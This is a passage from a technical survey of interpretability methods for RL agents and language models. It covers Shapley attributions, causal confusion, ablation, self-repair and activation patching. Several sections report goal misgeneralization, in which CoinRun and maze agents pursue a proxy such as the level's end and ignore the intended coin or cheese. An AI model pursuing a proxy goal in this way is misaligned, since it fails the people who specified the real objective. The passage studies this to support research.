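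In linear models, a penalty on large weights often determines which of these functions is fitted, since they all match the data equally well. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 2 for c + l, 4 for 2c and 2l, and 10 for 3c − l, so the fitted model divides the weight equally between c and l. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, it is 2 for each of the first three functions, and small variations in the data determine which one is fitted. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that Lasso, which uses the absolute penalty, tends to pick a few features from each correlated group.

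The outcome is harder to predict for a deep network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Although the reward had not favoured colour over shape, the agent went for the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

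Even a complete record of what an agent does may not determine its feature attributions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, computed an optimal policy and trained several networks to imitate it, each with a different random seed. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach, to find networks that behaved identically. The saliency rankings of the input features differed between some of these networks. Correlation between features may not explain all of the difference, because two networks can score the same action highest by different margins.

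### Two kinds of Shapley value

A trained network computes a fixed function, so an analyst can find out what it would output for a coin without a wall. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution should depend on that output. Most of the debate has been about Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

Treat the features as the team, and let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Add the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when it joins. With two features there are two orders, so

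φ(coin) = ½[v(coin) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(both) − v(wall)]

and the formula for the wall is the same with the two swapped. A network cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to fill in the unknown ones. The conditional version averages over observations that match the known features:

v(S) = E[V(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version fixes the known features and draws the others from the data as a whole, whether or not the combination ever occurs:

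v(S) = E[V(x_S, X_rest)]

Suppose that the network has learned V = 2c, that coin and wall always match, and that each is present half the time. We want to explain the output of 2 when both are in view. Under either version, v(nothing) = 1, v(coin) = 2 and v(both) = 2. The two differ only in v(wall). Among observations with a wall there is always a coin, so the conditional version gives v(wall) = 2. The interventional version puts a wall into every observation and leaves the coins as they were, which gives v(wall) = 1. Therefore:

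- conditional: φ(coin) = ½(2 − 1) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.5, and φ(wall) = ½(2 − 1) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.5;
- interventional: φ(coin) = ½(2 − 1) + ½(2 − 1) = 1, and φ(wall) = ½(1 − 1) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.

Both pairs add up to 1, the amount by which the output exceeds its average. The same calculation for all four functions gives:

| Function learned | Conditional (coin, wall) | Interventional (coin, wall) |
|---|---|---|
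| c + l | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3c − l | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 2c | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| 2l | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |

The conditional values are the same for all the functions because they involve only observations that occur, where the functions agree. The interventional values differ between the functions because computing them involves running the network on mismatched pairs.

Imperfect correlation has a weaker version of the same effect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional value for a linear model with two features, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with weights β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ:

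φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model does not use feature 1, then β₁ = 0, but the feature's attribution is still ρβ₂x₁/2. For example, if the coin and wall match in 90 per cent of observations, ρ is 0.8, and with β₂x₁ = 1 the unused wall has an attribution of 0.4.

### What each version is good for

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that conditional Shapley values credit features the model never uses, which would give a false alarm to an auditor checking for a forbidden feature. In one of their examples, the model computes y² and ignores x. The input (5, 5) is very rare, and in the rest of the data x is always 1 and y is 1 or 2. The output for (5, 5) is 25, about 22.5 above the average, and the conditional version gives half of that difference to x. The same problem appeared in a linear model they fitted to data on diabetes patients,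 where seven of the ten features received credit even though the model ignored them.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a causal argument. A network's inputs cause its output, regardless of what produced those inputs in the outside world. Setting some inputs leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the interventional average equals E[V | do(X_S = x_S)]. Conditioning on the wall also changes the distribution of the coin, just as observing the pill in the T-shaped maze changed the distribution of the floor type. Rozenfeld adds that the conditional value for two features is the average of two incompatible causal accounts, one in which the coin produces the wall and one in which the wall produces the coin.

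Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional Shapley values. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, because it could use features that correlate with sex, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar.

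Both values are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional value indicates that changing only the recorded sex would not affect the adjusted network's predictions. Those predictions still vary with sex in the population, as the conditional value indicates, and this variation is what matters to someone worried about discrimination.

Frye and colleagues also argue that interventional values can be wrong because they depend on the network's outputs for unrealistic inputs. They generated data with 20 features, in which an outlier was a point whose first five features disagreed with the other fifteen, and trained a model that detected every outlier. The interventional version failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two thirds when there was more, because mixing features from different points had created new outliers.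 But this test assumes that a correct explanation describes why the point is unusual in the data, which favours the conditional version.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice a "catch-22". It objects to the unrealistic inputs, but also to conditional values, because they depend on which features the analyst lists. If we add a third feature that always accompanies the coin and the wall, the coin's conditional value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the network is the same. This is a problem for agents that see pixels. If a coin covers 10 pixels and a wall 90, and any one of these pixels is enough to reveal the end of the level, the coin receives a tenth of the credit simply because it is small.

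Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the version that suits the purpose. They describe the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data". In a test on a model that predicts loan defaults, they moved an applicant's features to their average values in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the true causes, because the Lasso model had dropped some of those genes in favour of others that correlated with them.

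The interventional value better indicates what an agent's network would do if someone removed the wall from the input. Neither version represents how one feature causes another in the game. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds these causal relationships and shows that the result equals the interventional value when two features have a common cause, as the coin and wall do because the level generator places both. The results would differ if pressing a switch opened a door, because the switch would also receive credit for its effect through the door.

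### Correlations that the agent creates

An agent's actions shape what it observes, so recordings of its play contain correlations that the game's designer never put there. For example, an agent that always runs right at full speed will see coins only while doing so. In the CoinRun agent described above, the units that responded to coins also responded to the marker in the corner of the screen that indicates full speed to the right.

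de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, study what happens when a network learns from such recordings. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. Their main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, and its error on the recordings is low. On the road it does not brake for pedestrians, because the light only comes on after braking has begun. A network trained with the dashboard covered up drives well.

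Features in the current observation are correlated because the previous state and the previous action affect all of them. A feature that has no influence on the expert can therefore still predict what the expert does next. Suppose a driver switches between braking and accelerating once every 20 time steps on average. A policy that just repeats the last action will predict the driver's next action correctly 95 per cent of the time, but if it controls a stationary car that is braking, it will keep braking and the car will never move.

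De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the observations in several standard tasks. In Pong and two other Atari games, they drew it on the screen as a small symbol. Networks with and without the previous action learned to predict held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those that had it needed many more demonstrations to play as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the networks that had it predicted the expert better but earned less reward. The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues for a simulated car, with and without a record of its past positions. Perplexity here measures prediction error, so lower is better.

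| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Conditional Shapley values computed on the demonstrations would not show whether a network brakes for the light or for the pedestrian. If two networks differ in this respect but agree on all the demonstrations, both receive the same values.

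De Haan and colleagues propose training a single network that works with any subset of the features, by randomly masking some of them during training. They then search for the right subset, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions or by letting the network act and measuring its reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that they tested this in simplified environments to which they had deliberately added the misleading feature. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues avoid having to ask the expert or measure reward by varying each episode's starting state, although they demonstrate this only on two simple control tasks.

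Researchers also dispute the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the problem to covariate shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike the demonstrations. The paper describes the problem as unsolved under either diagnosis, since each instance has needed its own fix or costly queries to an expert. For the robot controller it studies, copying part of the input exactly solves the imitation problem, so more data would not remove the shortcut.

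Reinforcement learning removes some of these errors. An agent that brakes only after a light comes on will crash during training and lose reward, whereas an imitator only sees the expert's driving. But trial and error cannot separate features that always appear together in the environment, such as the coin and wall in CoinRun.

### The coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

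Counting collected coins would understate the failure, because an agent often runs into a coin that happens to lie in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues used as their baseline the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on their behaviour.

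They also tested the value function directly, using 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Of the four functions in the table, 2l is closest to this result. But a gradient map of the value function highlighted the coin as well as the end wall, so someone relying on the map alone would have overestimated the coin's effect.

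The policy and the value function followed different cues. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. Attributing the value estimate to the wall would therefore not have explained where the agent went.

### A direction for coins

The researchers who trained the earlier CoinRun agent had reported what looked like a coin detector. They computed integrated gradients from a hidden layer to the value function for a few thousand observations. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns, to find the most important directions in that layer. They named each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. One direction responded to coins and contributed positively to the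 value.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, wanted to reconcile this with an agent that ignores coins. They applied the same tools to levels with the coin in random places, and found that the coin generally no longer received positive credit. The single coin direction had also disappeared. Several directions now included coins, some of them mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called the results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggested that the network's way of detecting coins depends on the context.

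Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the earlier analysis, noted in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post that they had used the altered levels both to find the directions and to measure their contributions. The original coin direction might still contribute in those levels, but too little for the factorisation to select it. He suggested finding the directions in ordinary levels and then measuring the same ones in the altered levels. The altered levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed marker in the corner of the screen, so moving the coin was not the only change.

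Hilton's next objection is that a weaker attribution can have more than one cause. With a baseline of zeros, a unit's integrated-gradients share is its activation multiplied by the average gradient along the path. Suppose a coin unit's share falls from 3 points to 0.6. If its activation fell from 1 to 0.2 while the average gradient stayed at 3, the early layers no longer detect the coin. If the activation stayed at 1 while the average gradient fell from 3 to 0.6, the network still detects the coin but the later layers use it less. Hilton thought both had probably happened. Recording the activation and the gradient separately would show how much each had changed.

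He also warned against naming a direction after its most extreme examples. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for a platform, plus 0.2 if there is also a buzzsaw, and a tenth of platforms have buzzsaws. The strongest examples will all contain buzzsaws, so a researcher may well call the unit a buzzsaw detector, although nine times out of ten it responds to a platform alone. Hilton had seen something similar in the original agent, where one direction often responded to platforms without buzzsaws even though every example chosen to illustrate it contained one. A direction that gives coins only a small weight could look like a coin detector for the same reason.

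These objections weaken the claim that a coin direction explains the agent's behaviour. The earlier team had tested its buzzsaw and enemy directions by editing them out of the network, but had not done the same with the coin direction. The objections do not change the behavioural result, and Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

### Varying the levels

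The obvious remedy is to break the correlation, which for a trained agent means building test levels with a coin but no wall, a wall but no coin, both, and neither. The agent's responses fill in the bottom two rows of the first table and show which function the network has learned.

Before or during training, the designer can vary the levels so that the agent learns to rely on the right feature. If one level in fifty has a coin without a wall, c + l no longer fits the data exactly. Among functions that add a fixed amount for each feature, only 2c does. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level later collected them throughout the level.

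A few exceptions to a correlation are not always enough to stop an agent relying on the wrong feature. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the size of the region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was. Variety that leaves the correlation intact does not help at all. The CoinRun agents trained on levels with many different layouts, but the coin was at the end of every one.

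The designer therefore has to know which features to separate. Langosco and colleagues first described their agent as moving right, but acknowledged that heading for a tall wall would explain the same behaviour, and they needed the permeable wall to distinguish the two. Ten suspect features give 1,024 combinations to test, but changing one feature at a time takes only ten tests. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) uses this shortcut in an agent that chooses its own subgoals by finding which objects make a scene novel. The paper notes that the shortcut works when the features contribute roughly independently.

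Retraining with varied levels also produces a different network. If the new agent pursues the coin, this does not show how much the old one relied on the coin and how much on the wall.

Hilton and his co-workers proposed that varied training has a further benefit. Their diversity hypothesis holds that a network tends to develop features people can interpret if, and only if, its training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and they found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects. To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels, using seven different values, and trained two agents for each. Two of the researchers then independently judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. The table gives averages over the agents and judges.

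| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear. They described the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

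Some of their other results count against a simple version of it. Generating images that strongly activate a chosen unit works well on image classifiers, but it produced only clouds of colour for most layers of the CoinRun agent. Retraining with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects made no noticeable difference. The researchers suggested that visual variety may not help unless the task requires the network to use it.

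The coin direction is harder to interpret. Coins stood near the end wall in every training level, so their position relative to the wall never varied, yet the analysis found what looked like a clean coin detector. Varied layouts may have been enough for a true coin feature to form. Alternatively, the direction may have represented something like "coin at the end of the level", and looked clean only because the researchers had never seen a coin anywhere else. The network once responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. The shape was next to a wall, and the network's value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step.

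## Redundant components: when removing a cause changes nothing

The direct way to find out whether an agent uses a component is to remove it and see what changes. This test can mislead if a second component takes over. The agent then behaves as before, even if it was using the first component until the researcher removed it.

Such components are redundant, meaning that either of the two is enough to produce the behaviour. Redundancy differs from correlation because it is a property of the network's weights. A designer can separate correlated features, such as the coin and the wall, by building new levels, but new levels do not remove redundancy.

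### Either detector, or both

Suppose an agent has two detectors, A and B, and both fire as it approaches a buzzsaw. The agent jumps with probability 0.95 if its rule for jumping is satisfied and 0.05 if not. The table shows how much the probability of jumping falls after each ablation.

| Rule | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump if A or B fires | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
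| Jump only if A and B fire | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Under the first rule, a researcher who ablates one detector at a time will conclude that neither matters. Under the second, each detector gets credit for the whole effect, so their credits add up to twice the actual effect.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two causes occur together and either alone would have produced it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard example to neural networks: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so testing whether it would have broken anyway identifies neither throw as a cause. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. The counterpart in a network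 is a backup component that has little effect until the main one fails.

Redundancy can also depend on which output we measure. Let the probability of jumping be 1/(1 + e^(−z)) with z = 6(A + B) − 3. Removing one detector lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.95, and removing both lowers it to 0.05. But z falls by 6 when one detector is removed and by 12 when both are, so the effects on z add up. Mueller expected additive effects to be common in practice, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

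### Blinding the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

The researchers who found the coin direction in CoinRun also found a direction v that responded to buzzsaws, and they edited the network to remove it. To do this, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the projection matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

so that this layer no longer received anything along v. The direction lay almost entirely on one of the layer's 32 channels, so the edit came close to disconnecting that channel. They made a second agent blind to left-moving enemies in the same way, and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

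| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. This is strong evidence that the network uses the direction to avoid buzzsaws. The enemy edit gave less clear results, possibly because enemies can turn round. Some that hit the agent while moving right may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted.

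The first edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. In the last row, the buzzsaws were still in the level but the original agent could not see them, and it failed far more often than the edited agent. The edit caused 39 per cent as many extra failures as invisible buzzsaws did, or (12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37). The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure, but could not get beyond about 50 per cent without damaging the agent's other abilities.

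The agent must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Its network has no connections that skip a layer, so information about buzzsaws must have passed through the same layer in directions other than v. One candidate is a direction the researchers had labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Removing it together with v would show whether it carries this information.

It is unclear from the failure rates whether the detectors duplicate each other. Most buzzsaws might trigger several detectors, any one of which is enough. Or one detector might handle buzzsaws on the ground and another those on platforms, in which case no single observation involves redundancy. Researchers could distinguish these cases by replaying the same approach to the same buzzsaw and removing the detectors' directions one at a time and then together.

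Failure rates also depend on the agent's chances to correct itself. An agent that misses a buzzsaw in one frame may detect it in the next. If its remaining detectors have an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting the buzzsaw in each frame, and a jump would still save it in any of three frames, it will survive 66 per cent of the time. A network can also compensate for a missing component while it computes a single output.

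### Compensation within a single pass

Most of the evidence for this comes from transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The last step turns this total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

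A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a token's logit. Ablation measures its total effect, which also includes how later components change in response. We might expect the total effect to be larger, because removing a component also removes input that later ones use.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters often compensated when an earlier layer was ablated. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a player plays, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these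 two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

This model learned to compensate without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout therefore cannot explain the compensation here, though researchers had earlier suggested it as the reason models learn to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

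self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair makes up the other 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

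Some of this self-repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure a rough guide.

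Another source of self-repair is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. It is debatable whether ablation underestimates the head here. If the neuron always cancels 70 per cent of the head's output, then the head's net contribution is 0.3x, and the direct effect of x overstates it. With a dormant backup, by contrast, the head supplies the full x in normal operation, so ablation does underestimate it.

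### Measurements from 2026

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a counterweight that was active all along. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured how much each later direction contributed:

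E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup's contribution would stay flat until the core signal was weak enough, and then rise. A counterweight's contribution follows a straight line with negative slope γ. If own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, for example, it contributes −1 in normal operation and +0.5 once the core signal is neutral. Someone who saw only the ablation would mistake this change for a backup switching on.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, of which 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response. But they chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they tested these four models on a single kind of task. Their results are evidence against the view that self-repair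 has no simple explanation, though they do not establish that counterweights account for most of it elsewhere.

Components also oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their outputs. GPT-2, which has the best-documented backup heads, did not show this pattern, so this kind of correction cannot explain all compensation.

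In the models whose training could be followed, the pattern developed during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, so language models from these families would already have it before reinforcement learning begins.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights and backups can operate together. The researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, from the model Pythia-410M. As they removed more heads, the backup heads responded more strongly. The counterweights, which normally suppress copied tokens, suppressed them less and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. A counterweight can compensate only up to the amount it was suppressing. The backup heads did not respond in the same way when the researchers cut only their direct input from the retrieval heads, so they must have been reacting to something else as well.

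### Interaction effects in activation patching

Activation patching can run in two directions. "Noising" starts from a clean run, in which the behaviour occurs, and inserts one component's activations from a corrupted run, in which it does not. "Denoising" starts from the corrupted run and inserts the component's clean activations. With both detectors firing in the clean run and neither in the corrupted one, patching A has these effects:

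| Rule | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0 |

Mueller recommends doing both and counting a component as a cause if either changes the behaviour. This finds both detectors under either rule and takes only twice as much computation.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two results differ by an interaction effect:

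noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is −0.9 in the first row and +0.9 in the second. It can be proved that the interaction is zero if the output changes linearly between the two runs, and that it tends to be small if the runs have similar activations.

Their main case is a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier researchers had found a set of backups by ablating whole groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The most important name mover had a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction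 of −2.281, leaving a noising effect of 0.294. Ranking heads by noising instead of denoising moved it from first place to twelfth, and moved four backup heads from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.

Ranking by denoising can miss a different kind of head, one that helps only when the heads that use its output are also working normally. The circuit has 26 heads, including nine that help to detect the repeated name. All nine are among the top 26 by noising, but only one is by denoising. The correlation between the two rankings on this task was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

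Even an accurate score for every head would not predict the effect of removing several together, because the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more of the removed heads. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, and removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they favour the wrong name and removing them raises the difference by 1.08, so a single number cannot describe their importance.

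*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on the same task. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

The backup heads do not all behave alike, however. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 once the name movers were removed.

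### Searching for sets of components

In general, finding every set of components that matters jointly requires testing every set, and the number of sets doubles with each added component.

| Components | Single | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 channels in the CoinRun layer | 32 | 496 | 4,960 | about 4.3 billion |
| 144 heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

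Testing pairs is practical in small networks, but if any one of three detectors is enough to trigger a behaviour, ablating one or two of them will have no effect. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tested pairwise ablation on an artificial network with a known structure. A model learned from the results to predict the effects of untested ablations, and its average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 as the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56. The model identified redundant pairs well, but did not reliably identify pairs whose members work together.

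Researchers also use "redundancy" for opposite results. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of gene activity, applies the word to 20 pairs of features whose joint ablation had a smaller effect than the sum of the separate ablations. In the detector example, two components that are both needed produce this pattern. If two components can replace each other, ablating both does more damage than the sum of the separate effects.

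If researchers already know the main components, they can find backups with much less computation. Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that no score based on a single component in the intact model can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. But if two detectors are fully redundant, the researcher may not know which one to remove first, because neither stands out when ablated alone.

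Another option is to average over many sets of components. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* calculates Shapley values for components instead of input features, and the worth of each set is the system's performance with only that set intact. In the example, each detector gets 0.45 under either rule. These values divide the 0.9 correctly, but they do not show whether the agent needs one detector or both.

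Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied this method to a small network that plays Space Invaders. They had evolved the network instead of training it by reinforcement learning, and it scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. When they removed one connection at a time, removing the connection from unit 0 to itself did the most damage. But removing unit 0 along with all its connections did little harm.

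Unit 0 represents the action "do nothing". An input excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, the agent chooses this action too often and freezes. Removing the input as well restores normal play. The self-connection is therefore essential only while that input is present, which removing one component at a time could not show.

Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings because an exact calculation requires testing every subset of components. The self-connection received a high positive value and the input connection a negative one, which fits the mechanism. Unit 0 ranked first among the units, which is harder to accept because the agent plays about as well when only that unit is removed. Its rank comes from averaging over networks with many other parts missing, a condition in which the agent never plays.

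Sampling also remains expensive. For the 32 CoinRun channels, 1,000 orderings would take about 32,000 ablations, compared with 32 for testing each channel once.

One ablation can sometimes remove many copies of a feature. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating a single unit in a language model barely changed its predictions, because many units carried the same feature. It recommends removing the feature's direction instead, which deletes the feature from all of those units at once. This works only if the copies share a direction. In CoinRun, removing the buzzsaw direction left the agent with other ways to detect buzzsaws.

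The CoinRun researchers' test with invisible buzzsaws does not require a search for redundant components. Hiding an object from the agent while leaving it in the game cuts off every route that depends on seeing it. The test does not identify these routes, but it measures their combined effect, which can be compared with the effect of ablating any set of components. An explanation of how the agent detects buzzsaws is incomplete if ablating all the components it includes leaves the failure rate well below the 32.20 per cent measured with invisible buzzsaws.

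## Interventions that take the network outside what it was trained on

In ablation, patching and steering, the researcher puts the network into a chosen state and records what it does. If the network never enters that state on its own, its behaviour there may differ greatly from its normal behaviour. The measurement is still correct, but only for a state that does not arise when the agent plays.

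A small function shows how large the difference can be. Let a unit late in the network compute

f = x₁ + 5·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

where x₁ and x₂ are two activations that were equal on every training observation. The second term was therefore always zero, and f was equal to x₁. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0, raising both by 2 raises f by 2. Raising x₁ alone by 2 raises f by 2 + 5 × 1.5 = 9.5. A researcher who tried only the second intervention would think x₁ almost five times as influential as it is in normal operation. Training had no reason to correct the second term, because a term that is always zero never affects the reward.

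Smaller interventions are safer. Raising x₁ alone by 0.4 raises f by 0.4, just as raising both would. But an intervention that small often doesn't change the agent's action, which tempts researchers to use larger ones.

A designer can separate correlated inputs, such as CoinRun's coin and wall, by building new levels, but there may be no observation that separates the activations x₁ and x₂ inside the network. The small agent in the first section jumped on an empty floor when we steered it along (0, 1), although none of its four possible observations produces the activations (0, 1).

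### Choosing a replacement value

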